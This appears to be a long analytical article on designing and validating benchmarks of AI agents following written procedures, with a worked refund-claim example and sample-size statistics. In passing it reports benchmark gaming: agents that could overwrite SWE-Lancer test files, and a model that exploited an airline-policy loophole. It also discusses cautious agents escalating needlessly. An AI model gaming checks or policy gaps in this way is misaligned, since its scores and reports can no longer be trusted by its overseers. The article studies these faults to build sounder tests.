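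Sixteen models were then tested on 7,458 cases, with the guideline provided. When the case was written out in full, Qwen3-235B-A22B had the highest final accuracy, at 75.8%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 75.4%. When the model had to get the patient's details one question at a time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, at 45.4%. Its 30-point drop may come from failing to request the right details. Formatting errors don't explain the drop, because the model completed 99% of those conversations in the required format.

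The benchmark also compares the model's steps with the guideline's. A program lines up the two sequences in order, using a judge model's ratings of how well each pair of steps matches, from 0 to 1. The path's mismatch score is the average mismatch, so matches of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 would give 25%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest mismatch score on written cases, 28.4%, but its final accuracy was 63.1%. A model can follow most of the path closely and still reach the wrong answer by taking the wrong branch at the end.

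In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) let small models read the patient's record but had a program choose the path. On the same benchmark, this raised agreement with the correct conclusion from 83% to 96% for Qwen3-8B and from 74% to 92% for Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark's answers come from decision trees, which suits a program that follows one. On another guideline benchmark, the gain was under half a point. The study tested only small models.

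Aircraft emergency procedures are shorter and stricter. The handbook for the Cessna 172S, a small single-engine plane, warns pilots who have used a fire extinguisher in the cabin to make sure the fire is out before letting in outside air. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns the handbooks of the Cessna and a twin-engine Piper into 73 tasks with 259 safety constraints. The agent reads instruments and sets switches while an imagined colleague flies the plane. The agent passes a task only if it reaches every goal without breaking a constraint, and correcting a switch later doesn't erase a violation.

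Each of 12 models tried every task three times. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, passing 72.6% of its runs and passing all three runs on 53.4% of the tasks. Of the 1,604 failed runs across all models, two thirds reached every critical goal but left something else undone. For ten of the models, more than half of the missed steps were ones the model had carried out in another run of the same task.

The models had no access to the handbook text, so the test partly measures memory as well as procedure following. Testing memory is fairer for the emergency actions that the Cessna handbook prints in bold and tells pilots to memorise than for the other steps, which a pilot could read from the checklist.

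The handbooks are public, and Yuan and colleagues can't rule out that models trained on them, but any such training wasn't enough to make the models follow them reliably. On 20 tasks where several models gave the same plausible but wrong reason for departing from the handbook, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 40% of runs, against 80% on a comparison set. The models seem to have relied on general knowledge of flying where these particular aircraft required something different.

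Nuclear plants have procedures for routine operation and emergencies. *NuHF Claw* (2026), a paper on AI support for control rooms, includes part of a shutdown procedure. The control system first cuts power to about half. The operator then alternates between reducing the flow of feedwater, which raises the steam generator's outlet temperature, and inserting control rods, which lowers it. Before starting the shutdown loop, the operator has to compare valve positions with a table. Kang and Lee, nuclear engineers in South Korea, point out that in an emergency, operators with static procedures must search for the steps that apply while conditions in the plant change.

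Laboratory protocols often contain mistakes. *LabCompiler* (2026) tests whether models can find and repair them. Its 2,000 artificial examples each have a wrong value or reagent, a missing critical step, an inconsistency between steps or an ambiguous instruction. It also uses protocols containing real errors made by teams in iGEM, a student synthetic biology competition, together with experts' corrections.

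Runbooks, or troubleshooting guides, are instructions engineers follow when a computer system fails. Mao and colleagues studied 92 of them from nine Microsoft teams. Most have 5 to 15 steps and about 3,000 tokens. Four annotators, including two engineers who handle such failures, labelled defects in the guides.

| Type of defect | Share of all defects |
|---|---|
| Unclear or imprecise instructions | 37.4% |
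| Faults in database queries | 27.2% |
| Missing or unexplained data | 20.4% |
| Poor layout | 9.9% |
| Wrong or unclear next step | 5.1% |

Most of the guides were not ready for an agent to use, so engineers revised 15 of them before the test. A run passed only if both the path and the diagnosis matched a human's label. GPT-4.1, an old OpenAI model, passed 71% of runs with a ReAct harness, 80% with a harness that uses a planner and a coder, and 94% with StepFly, which turns the guide into a graph and uses it to schedule the steps. A company with unrevised guides should expect lower scores.

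### Work as written and work as done

One of the Microsoft guides covers drops in a service's availability. It tells the engineer to check for a known error, then a faulty code change, then a problem in another service that this one depends on. The last of these was the cause in about 73% of the guide's incidents, and an engineer who knows this will be tempted to check it first.

In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done* (2017), the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel distinguishes "work-as-imagined", which is what designers, managers and authorities assume happens or should happen, from "work-as-done", which is what actually happens as people cope with conditions the plan didn't foresee. He argues that people have to adjust because time and resources are limited, so the gap isn't simply disobedience. He also argues that these adjustments usually keep work safe but sometimes cause failures.

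Degani and Wiener (1990) note in *Human factors of flight-deck checklists*, a study for NASA, that aviation accident investigators often name a misused or skipped checklist as a cause or contributing factor. They also examine how production pressure affects how crews use checklists. For example, a late departure gives a crew a reason to hurry through items that have been fine on every previous flight.

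Flight Safety Foundation (1991) describes a disagreement over what belongs on a checklist. The engineering view is that a list meant to confirm the aircraft's configuration should cover every item. Others focus on the people using the list and say it has to suit their limits, which may mean leaving items out. Agents don't get bored, so their checklists could perhaps be longer, although they also have trouble with long texts.

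### Whether a test should follow the document or the expert

Suppose supervisors at the online shop have told staff informally that they needn't ask about anything under $300, but step 4 still has the $200 limit. An agent that refunds a $250 coffee grinder without asking passes if the test is based on the shop's practice and fails if it is based on the document.

Documents can be wrong, vague or incomplete, as the Microsoft guides were, which is a reason to draw procedures from practice instead. *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (2025) adds that people often learn procedures by watching others and that written versions go out of date quickly, so it recommends that agents learn from demonstrations or experience. Another reason is that employers mostly want the job done as their best people would do it.

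Some tests already use real practice as their standard. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026), who work at the software company Benchling, built *BenchBench-Protocol* by comparing published laboratory protocols with versions that scientists had changed on Benchling's platform for their own experiments. They turned the differences into 149 tasks, each with a scientist's question and a weighted list of points that a good answer should cover. Scientists with doctorates reviewed the tasks. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the other eight models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Models did worse where the answer depended on an expert's unwritten sense of the best approach. The researchers chose difficult tasks, so models may do better on routine protocol changes.

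BenchBench-Protocol tests whether a model can adapt a procedure, which is a different ability from following one. The argument for scoring models against the written procedure, rather than against what experts do in practice, depends on that difference. An agent that has read only the $200 limit can't know about the informal $300 one, so a test based on practice would measure whether it guesses local custom. Experts also disagree, and some of their habits are the shortcuts that investigators find after accidents. A written procedure gives the scorer a fixed standard for judging each run, and someone in authority has approved it.

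Whether a benchmark takes its correct answers from guidelines or from clinicians' decisions can change how good a system appears. LungCURE, a set of 1,000 lung cancer cases, compares a model's treatment plan with the one clinicians chose. Lu and colleagues' system scored between 50 and 71 out of 100 for agreement with those plans, even when it was given the correct cancer stage. On Chen and colleagues' benchmark, where the correct answer comes from the guideline, the system reached the right conclusion in over 90% of cases. The tasks and measures differ too much to attribute the whole gap to doctors departing from guidelines, but a system that followed a guideline perfectly would lose points wherever the doctors had departed from it.

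In a test of procedure following, the document should determine what counts as correct, but only after people who do the work have reviewed it and its owner has approved the corrections. At the shop, that means asking the supervisors about the $300 habit, then either changing step 4 or telling staff to stop. In Mao and colleagues' study, engineers similarly revised the troubleshooting guides before the test.

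Because practice keeps changing, the document will need correcting again. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes an agent that suggests edits to the runbook whenever a support ticket closes. The same approach could alert the owner of the refund procedure to an informal $300 limit, which the owner might well have good reasons to reject.

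## What makes a procedure valid test material

Once the supervisors and the procedure's owner settle on the $200 limit, the shop's document is a fair standard, but it can still make a poor test. An agent would probably refuse a customer who reports damage after three months even if it hadn't read step 2, so passing that case is weak evidence that it follows procedures.

### Five conditions

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the ability in question. For procedure following, the strength of that evidence depends on two probabilities:

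strength of a pass = P(pass | the agent followed the procedure) / P(pass | it did not)

Suppose agents pass a test 95% of the time when they follow the procedure and 19% of the time when they don't. A pass then multiplies the odds that an agent followed the procedure by the ratio of those rates, which is five. If both rates are 95%, a pass is no evidence that the agent followed the procedure. A dataset builder can raise the ratio by making the test harder to pass without following the procedure, and by removing faults that make agents fail even when they follow it. These two aims lead to five conditions for valid test material.

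1. The right answer depends on the procedure.
2. Experts who read the procedure agree on the right action, or on the set of acceptable actions.
3. An agent can complete the case with the tools it has.
4. A failed run reflects a failure to follow the procedure, and not an unreadable file or a fault in a tool, the harness or the scorer.
5. The models have not learned the material in training.

Psychologists use two further checks, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. Tests of the same ability should produce similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should produce different results (discriminant validity). The model rankings from two procedure benchmarks should therefore resemble each other more than they resemble the ranking from a mathematics test. These checks require results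 from many models, whereas a dataset builder can examine most of the five conditions one case at a time.

### Two reviews of benchmark quality

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks of language models' abilities. They selected these from 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, using a keyword search, screening by a small language model, and review by 29 experts. Of the 445 papers, 78% defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

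The reviewers agreed only moderately. For 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The sample also predates most of the procedure benchmarks.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 17 well-known agent benchmarks, wrote a checklist and applied it to ten. They consider a task valid when an agent can solve it if and only if it has the ability the task targets, and an outcome check valid when it reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in their outcome checks, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

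| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Doing nothing passes the tasks that call for a refusal | An idle agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the test files | 100% is possible without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers but not the layout of the data | Scores about 31 points too high |
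| OSWorld (computer use), browser tasks | Websites changed, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |

The agent that did nothing beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Zhu and colleagues chose popular benchmarks, so their figures don't show how common such faults are in other benchmarks.

### Whether the answer depends on the document

The simplest way to test whether the cases depend on the procedure is to run all of them without it. The agent's score should fall to what guessing or habit would produce, not to zero, because an agent that has to choose between paying and refusing will often be right by luck. A builder should also run agents that do nothing, refuse everyone or pay everyone.

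The other test is to change one rule and check which right answers change. If the shop raises the limit in step 2 from 14 days to 30, the right answer changes for damage reported on day 20, but not for day 3 or day 90. The day 3 and day 90 cases can still test other steps, but each rule needs at least one case whose right answer changes when the rule does.

Changing a rule can also expose a scorer that never checks it. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine public benchmarks of decisions under written rules. In one WorkArena++ task, the agent must schedule requests no more than an hour apart, but the scorer allows 24 hours and accepted a schedule with a two-hour gap. One task in TheAgentCompany requires the agent to tell managers what their equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. Replies with the right totals but the wrong verdict on the budget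 got full credit.

Sometimes the document doesn't contain the answer. Xiao and Cai found a question in LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, that depends on a table of tax rates missing from the extract the model receives. In PolicyGuardBench, where a model judges whether an agent's actions broke a policy, they found 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting answers, so no model that responds consistently to the same text could get them all right.

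### Whether experts agree and the tools suffice

To test agreement, at least two people who know the work should each write down the required actions for every case, without seeing the answer key or each other's answers. They should use only the document, because they may otherwise apply rules from memory that it doesn't contain, such as an informal $300 limit. If they match the key in 85% of cases, we can't expect a careful agent to do much better. Having a model clean up the material doesn't replace this test, since checkers accepted only 81.5% of the procedures they sampled from Rahmani and colleagues' StepBench.

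Answer keys that come from a program need the same check. In RuleArena's tax tasks, taxpayers must enter zero on the form if a subtotal is negative, but the program that computed the answers left that step out. When Xiao and Cai restored it, 27 of the 300 stored answers changed. A faulty program can also produce a correct total. One program in DeonticBench, another set of legal tasks, counted a taxpayer's father twice and left out the taxpayer, but still reached the correct total of $4,000 because each exemption was $2,000.

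To test whether a case can be completed, a script can perform the expected actions in a fresh copy of the environment. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which adds customers' emotions to tasks like τ-bench's, used this method for its 580 tasks. Its builders also reviewed every task by hand and found 101 that needed correction. A person using the tools completed selected tasks that every model had failed in every attempt, so those tasks were possible.

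A script that runs the answer key with the tools can't replace the experts. If the key wrongly includes a refund for a late claim, the refund tool may still issue it, and the run would show only that the tools allow the wrong answer.

### Whether something else caused the failure

An agent may fail because it never managed to read the procedure. In HANDBOOK.md, for instance, it has to use its tools to extract the text from a PDF, Word file or web page. To separate reading from following, a dataset builder can run the same cases with the relevant text pasted into the instructions. If the score rises from 40% to 60%, the 20-point difference comes from opening the file, finding the rule and keeping it in view. The test should still include the original files, because employees have to read PDFs too, but a company that can paste in the text needs to know both scores.

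Detecting harness faults requires a second harness, or at least a repaired one. SOP-Bench's aircraft inspection score was 45% or 97%, depending on the harness. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how the AI company Z.ai repaired the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench so that its tasks ran properly in one coding harness. One repair installed a program whose absence had crashed the agent. Z.ai reports that these repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

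A faulty scorer can severely distort test results. In a set of 96 tax questions from LegalBench, the scorer deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as about $26 million. It also rejected every answer to questions whose correct answer was zero. Xiao and Cai corrected both faults and rescored the same responses from three models. The number of answers accepted per model rose from 8 or 9 to between 87 and 91.

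Scorers can also inflate results. ConditionalQA's scorer skipped questions for which a model gave no valid answer. Gemma 4 31B gave no valid answer to 53 of 285 questions, and its score fell from 58% to 47% when Xiao and Cai counted those as wrong.

Panavas and colleagues looked for this kind of fault in HANDBOOK.md by running models on each task repeatedly. They revised any criterion that a correct reading of the handbook couldn't meet or that a plainly wrong solution could meet. Builders who look mainly at failed runs may fix the criteria that are too strict but miss those that are too easy, so they should also inspect a sample of passing runs.

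### Errors in τ-bench

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025), an Amazon study of agents' mistakes, reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench. In one retail task, the policy allows a customer to exchange an item only for a different version of it, but the answer key exchanges the item for itself, so an agent that obeyed the policy would fail. The researchers estimate that such errors limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

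They also judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones left out necessary detail. For example, a simulated customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when two are on file and the answer key accepts only one. Their corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, changes both the answers and the instructions.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
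|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 went from last of the three models to first, so someone choosing by the original scores could have picked the wrong one. Correcting the keys could have added only about 30 points, since the old ceiling was about 70%. GPT-5 gained almost 34, so clearer instructions or chance probably account for some of its gain. If OpenRouter's leaderboard uses the uncorrected tasks, the 70% estimate may be a little low, because the best airline score there is 80%.

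Xiao and Cai distinguish corrections that change only the answer key or the scorer from those that change what the model reads. With the first kind, testers can rescore saved responses, and any difference comes from the correction. The second kind requires new runs, which mix the effect of the correction with the effect of an easier or clearer task.

The benchmark's second version still had errors. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two bookings and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 and answered $708. It failed because the scorer checked for 1628, a total that included the cancelled bookings.

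*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, found that invalid tasks lowered strong models' scores, while the scoring inflated the results of small models such as Qwen3.5-4B by accepting empty and malformed output. Together, these faults make the gap between strong and weak models look smaller than it is.

Faulty tasks can be removed or fixed. Princeton University removed them and gives the two versions of its benchmark separate pages. The best score is 58.8% on *τ-bench (airline, original)*, which has all 50 tasks, and 83.1% on *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which omits 24 tasks with known problems. Removing tasks is quick, but the benchmark loses those tasks' coverage of the rules. Sierra instead made more than 75 fixes in τ³-bench, based on the Amazon audit, and also credits contributions from Anthropic.

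### When the procedure itself is unclear

Correcting an answer key is straightforward only if the policy has one right answer. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found 17 places in τ²-bench's airline and retail policies where a competent reader could defend more than one action. Cao asked four questions about each clause, which a builder can do before testing any model:

- Does the clause cover this situation?
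- Does it deal with edge cases?
- Does it combine clearly with the other clauses?
- Does it depend on something it doesn't state?

Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on such a gap. GPT-5 passed 32% of its runs on those tasks and 64.5% on the rest, while two weaker models did only about five percentage points worse on the seven. With so few tasks, the difference between the models could be due to chance. Models were also more likely to pass one of these seven tasks in some runs and fail it in others.

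Readers can disagree even about whether a clause is unclear. The airline policy lets an agent offer a certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". Cuadron and colleagues read this to mean that a customer who keeps the booking unchanged gets no certificate, so they treated an answer key that issued one as wrong. Cao considers both readings defensible. The disagreement matters because a wrong key needs a new answer, whereas an unclear clause needs clearer wording or more than one accepted answer.

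Dataset builders can fix a flawed procedure by rewriting its text. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy, for instance, because basic economy flights can't be changed but passengers can upgrade to a cabin where changes are allowed. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's documentation, quotes the company as finding that the model stopped using this route once the policy ruled out every path to a change. A clearer rule also settles future cases. Sierra instead changed individual tasks and left the airline policy as it was, and Cao found that two of those tasks now have opposite answers under the same pair of rules.

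But the company's own document hasn't been cleaned. If real procedures are full of gaps and the test procedures have none, the score will overestimate how well the agent does at work. The company could clean its document too, but it would have to find the gaps first.

A builder can instead leave the text alone and accept every defensible answer. Similarly, when a task doesn't match its test, Terminal-Bench's maintainers often loosen the test, because spelling out what it checks would give away part of the solution. That reason is weaker for procedures, which are supposed to tell the worker what to do. Accepting several answers also creates a serious problem. An agent could give one delayed passenger a $150 certificate, refuse the next passenger in the same position, and pass both times, even though few airlines would consider that following a policy.

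The remaining choice is to make asking or escalating the right answer. A careful employee often does this, and it keeps the procedure's gaps in the test. But someone still has to decide which cases are unclear enough to escalate, and the disagreement over the certificate suggests that experts won't always agree. Rewarding escalation also favours timid agents. In one of the seven airline tasks, the correct answer is to hand the customer to a person. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which Cao describes as the most cautious of the three models, did so in all four runs, and we can't tell from the score whether it recognised the gap or was merely cautious. Each unclear case therefore needs a matching clear case in which escalating counts as a failure. The procedure also needs a line telling the worker to escalate when a rule is unclear.

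The best way to handle disputed cases probably depends on what the procedure's owner wants. If the owner doesn't care which of two actions the agent takes, the scorer should accept both. If the owner prefers one, the procedure should include that preference. If the owner wants to decide such cases individually, the agent should escalate them. Where nobody can reach the owner, as with many published SOPs, it is safer to leave the disputed cases out of the main score and report them separately.

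### Keeping answers out of training data

Developers can contaminate a benchmark without copying its answers. Bean and colleagues point out that many people working to improve the same score will gradually select methods that suit that test. They recommend checking for contamination when the benchmark is built and holding back some tasks for later comparison.

New material is the most direct defence against memorisation, but it starts to become less effective once it is published. New procedures may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that the model had memorised the old ones.

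A private test set stays useful longer than a public one, but outsiders can't check it. Amazon, Princeton and Cao could find τ-bench's errors because the tasks were public. A private airline test with the same faults might have continued to rank GPT-5 last. Private tasks, like business logs, can also leak when testers send them to a developer's model. A public sample built the same way as the private set lets outsiders inspect the method, though not every answer.

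Altering rules, as HANDBOOK.md does for every task, takes less work than writing new procedures and can reveal memorisation. Suppose a published procedure has a 14-day limit and the test version has a 10-day one. An agent that accepts one report on day 12 may have miscounted, but if it keeps accepting reports that late, it is probably using the old limit. Alterations can also introduce contradictions. In HANDBOOK.md, a step in one chapter may depend on an authority named in another and a template in a third, so changing one can leave the others out of date. The experts need to check the procedure again after each change.

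A more basic worry is that altered rules may test resistance to habit more than real work does. For example, a model trained mostly on 30-day policies might misapply a 10-day limit. Workers face similar conflicts when they change employers or when a long-standing rule changes. But a new employee usually gets training and remembers earlier corrections, while an agent may start every case with only the document.

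The conflict is realistic if real organisations use the new value. For example, six and twelve months are both believable limits for the age of a laboratory result. Builders should avoid altering rules that the organisation doesn't control, such as legal deadlines and safe doses of medicine. An agent that objects to an illegal deadline may be right, and experts would disagree about how to score it.

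Builders can also measure the effect of habit by running the same kinds of case under the usual rule and the altered one. Suppose an agent passes 90% of cases under the usual rule and 70% under the altered one. A shop with unusual rules can expect results closer to 70%, while one with ordinary rules can expect results closer to 90%, provided the higher figure doesn't come from memorising the test.

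## What a realistic procedure dataset would contain

To test an agent on its damaged-delivery procedure, the shop has to set up a small working environment for the agent and decide beforehand which actions count as right, in addition to providing the nine steps and a set of old claims.

### The parts of one item

| Part | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The procedure in the format staff use, with its version history | Tests whether the agent finds and reads the rules in force |
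| The request | Starts the work without repeating the rules |
| Starting records | Supply the facts that decide the path |
| Tools | Let the agent look things up and act, rightly or wrongly |
| People who can be asked | Supply approvals, confirmations and missing facts |
| Permitted paths | Define which steps, in which orders, count as correct |
| Forbidden actions | Catch an agent that does the job and also does harm |
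| Checks | Turn the required results and forbidden actions into a pass or fail |
| Record of source and reviewers | Shows where the rules came from and who agreed on the answer |

The agent has access to the procedure, request, records, tools and people. The testers hide everything else, including the checks, because an agent that could open the checks could copy the answers from them.

The tools should let the agent make mistakes. If the refund tool blocks every payment that lacks an approval, the final records can't show whether the agent tried to make an unapproved payment. A shop that uses such a block should also test with it, but that test measures the agent and the block together.

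### A $240 refund that has to wait

On 6 March a customer reports that a $240 stand mixer, delivered on 3 March, arrived with a cracked bowl. The customer has sent a photo and has had no earlier refunds. A manager asks the agent to deal with the claim today, following the refund procedure.

The folder contains two PDFs, "Refunds" and "Refunds final". One is version 4, which has been in force since 1 February and requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above $200. The other is version 3, which nobody deleted and which sets the limit at $250. In the refund desk's chat channel, someone has written "Mixer refund approved, go ahead". The staff directory lists the writer as a warehouse team leader. The agent can message the supervisor on duty, who won't answer before the run ends. A language model plays the customer, who replies promptly.

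The nine steps alone don't settle what the agent should do here, so version 4 needs three more rules:

- Only a refund supervisor listed in the staff directory can approve a refund.
- The worker must save the customer's photo to the case.
- While waiting for approval, the worker must mark the case "on hold" and tell the customer that the shop is reviewing the claim.

The right course of action is then as follows.

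1. Open both PDFs and use version 4.
2. Find the order and confirm that the customer reported the damage within 14 days.
3. Save the photo to the case.
4. Compare $240 with the $200 limit and look for an approval.
5. Look up the writer of the chat message and find that they can't approve refunds.
6. Ask the supervisor on duty, giving the order number and price.
7. Put the case on hold, tell the customer that the shop is reviewing it, and stop.

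| Required results | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|
| The supervisor has a request with the order number and price | Issuing a refund, credit or replacement |
| The photo is in the case | Telling the customer that the shop has approved or refused the claim |
| The case is on hold | Changing any other order, case or file |
| The customer knows that the shop is reviewing the claim | |

Programs can check nearly all of this, though a person or a model has to judge what the agent told the customer. The programs should require the right content but accept it in different forms. For example, the programs Panavas and colleagues wrote for HANDBOOK.md accept different date formats.

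The permitted paths let the agent do many of the steps in different orders. It can write to the customer before the supervisor, or check the staff directory before counting the days. It can also miss the team leader's message and still pass, because it asked the right person. So the item tests whether the agent seeks a valid approval, but not whether it can recognise an invalid one.

An agent that pays may have used the old limit in the PDF or accepted the team leader's word in the chat. The trace may show which. The shop can also test this by running the item once without the old PDF and once without the chat message.

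### The altered twin

The twin is a copy of the item in which version 4's limit is $250. The old PDF's limit changes to $200, so that it still gives the wrong answer. The $240 refund for the mixer now needs no approval, and the agent must check the refund history, state the return conditions, get the customer's confirmation, pay the refund and log it. An agent that waits for the supervisor fails because it hasn't paid the refund.

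| Agent | Original | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Follows version 4 | Holds and passes | Pays and passes |
| Follows version 3 but checks who approved | Pays and fails | Holds and fails |
| Accepts anyone's approval | Pays and fails | Pays and passes |
| Always waits for a supervisor | Holds and passes | Holds and fails |

An agent that always waits would score 50% if the two items were scored separately, so the shop should also report how many pairs the agent gets entirely right. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents that act for organisations, similarly uses "paired permission worlds" to test whether an agent can tell permitted actions from prohibited ones by checking who is asking, what the policy allows and what the records contain.

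### Building the company before the tasks

The mixer item's folder contains only the two PDFs the item needs, but a real employee might have to find the procedure among hundreds of files. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured how much this matters. They built a fictional pharmaceutical company, PharmaCo, from a real company's donated records, removed identifying details, and then added tasks. What an agent can see depends on the version of the company's materials, the date, and the agent's job. In some jobs, it can see 775 files.

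Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, turned events from the company's history into eight tasks. For each task, each expert also picked the files they thought an agent would need, usually about nine. Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol then did the tasks both ways, in 192 runs.

| | Experts' selection | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 76.7% | 68.0% |
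| Criteria for which the agent read the necessary evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria met once the agent had read it | 82.7% | 84.2% |

The agents lost points because they didn't find the evidence. Once they had found it, the extra files didn't confuse them. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points with all the files but by only 7.7 with the experts' selections, so a test with only the selected files would have hidden much of its advantage. Swapping one expert's selection for the other's also changed the pass rate on a task by 6.6 points on average.

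These figures are rough because they come from only eight tasks at one company. The 95% interval for the 8.7-point drop runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points. The agents were also preparing documents for sign-off, which isn't quite procedure following. But an agent has to find the refund procedure before it can follow it, so the dataset should set the mixer claim in a shop with many other orders, channels and documents.

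A shared company also makes more items possible. Moving the mixer claim to January, when version 3 was in force, creates another twin without rewriting a rule, because the agent should then pay without asking. *AutoBuddy* (2026), a test of office agents, automates more of the work. Its generator creates an organisation with dated roles and access rights, and code works out the right result of each event from the rule that governs it. People still have to confirm that the code matches the written rule.

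### Choosing the cases

The set needs cases on all six refund paths, and the overall score should weight each path's pass rate by that path's share of real claims. The number of cases on each path affects how precise the weighted score is. Suppose an agent's true pass rate is 90% on every path, the paths occur as often as in the earlier example, and the shop is limited to 120 cases.

| How the shop divides 120 cases | 95% margin on the weighted score |
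|---|---|
| At random | 5.4 points |
| 20 on each path | 9.5 points |
| 70 on ordinary refunds of $200 or less, 10 on each other path | 6.1 points |

Using the same number of cases for each path gives a poor estimate because ordinary refunds make up 70% of claims but would be only a sixth of the cases. The uneven division is nearly as precise as a random sample and still puts ten cases on the rarest path, where a random sample would probably have one or none. Ten cases are enough to notice a frequent mistake, since an agent that fails half the time on that path would pass all ten about once in a thousand tries.

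To find out whether length or branching causes failures, the dataset should vary one while keeping the other fixed. The shop could put the same nine steps in a 2-page, a 20-page and a 100-page manual. It could also write manuals of similar length with two, four and eight decision points. The two sets would share the 2-page manual with four decision points, so there would be five versions in total. Testing every combination would take nine versions, but would also show whether a long manual makes branches harder to follow.

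*Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which measures how often persistent agents break rules at work, is built in a similar way. Each of its 97 scenarios has three versions, with the rule in a different position in each. Each version has two variants with different names, amounts and wording, which makes 582 tasks.

The shop should keep part of the dataset private, with each item in the same part as its twins and variants. If the mixer item were public and its twin private, developers could train on everything in the twin except the limit. Holding back all the items for a given procedure, or a given company, avoids this.

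### How many tasks are enough

The best July score on HANDBOOK.md was 36.2%, from four runs on each of 65 tasks. How precise that figure is depends on how much the repeated runs add. With T tasks, k runs of each and a pass rate of p, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/T × (r + (1 − r)/k) ].

Here r is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences in task difficulty. If r is 1, the agent always passes or always fails a given task, so repeated runs add no information and the margin is about 12 points. If r is 0, all 260 runs are independent and the margin is about 6 points.

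The true margin is probably nearer 12 points. GPT 5.4 passed 64% of its runs on τ²-bench's airline tasks and passed 46% of the tasks on all four runs. These figures fit an r of about 0.6, under the standard assumption that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution. The same r on HANDBOOK.md would give a margin of about 10 points. Doubling the number of tasks would reduce that to 7, while running each task 100 times would reduce it only to 9, though the extra runs would be useful for measuring reliability.

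Variants of one task add less information than new tasks do. If the six versions of each scenario in *Unfinished-Bench* always gave the same result, 582 tasks would be as informative as 97, and the margin of error on a score of 50% would be 10 points instead of 4. Hua and Lian account for this kind of overlap by resampling whole tasks when they calculate their intervals.

Distinguishing similar models requires much larger sets. Suppose two models' true pass rates are 36% and 41%. If each model attempted every task in its own random sample once, each sample would need about 1,480 tasks for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

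Paired comparison, in which both models do the same tasks, can reduce that number. Tasks that both pass or both fail contribute nothing to the difference, so only the rest create uncertainty. If exactly one model passes on a share d of the tasks, the number needed for a five-point difference is about

7.85 × (d − 0.05²)/0.05²,

where 7.85 comes from the 80% chance and the 5% level.

| Tasks on which exactly one model passes | Tasks needed |
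|---|---|
| 47%, as when the models' results are unrelated | 1,480 |
| 25% | 780 |
| 15% | 460 |

ORGWorld shows why researchers should publish results for each task. In Wong's results, Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6%) and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%). If Fable solved every day that Gemini solved and eight others, a split that lopsided would happen by chance less than 1% of the time between equally good models. If Fable alone solved 14 days and Gemini alone solved six, the chance would be about 12%. Both cases give the same percentages, but only the first would be good evidence that Fable is better.

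### What trained people would score

If trained staff pass 95% of the items and an agent passes 52%, the gap shows how much the agent needs to improve. If staff pass only 60%, the items may be unfair or the scoring may be too strict for any worker.

Several of the best-known procedure benchmarks give little basis for comparing models with people. Panavas and colleagues give no human score for HANDBOOK.md, and the results tables in Wang and colleagues' 2025 SOP-Maze paper list only models. For CXBench, Yu and colleagues had an expert judge agents' traces, which tests the scoring but not how well people do the tasks.

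*SOP-Bench* includes difficulty ratings from three experts, on a scale from 1 to 10, but these are a poor substitute for scores.

| Procedure | Experts' difficulty rating | Best agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Patient intake | 4.3 | 100% |
| Warehouse inspection | 4.7 | 69% |
| Referral abuse, hard | 8.7 | 98% |
| Video annotation | 9.7 | 58% |

Across all 13 procedures, Claude 4 Opus with ReAct tends to score lower on those that experts rate as harder (the correlation is about −0.5). But the ratings don't measure how often a person would get the warehouse inspection right.

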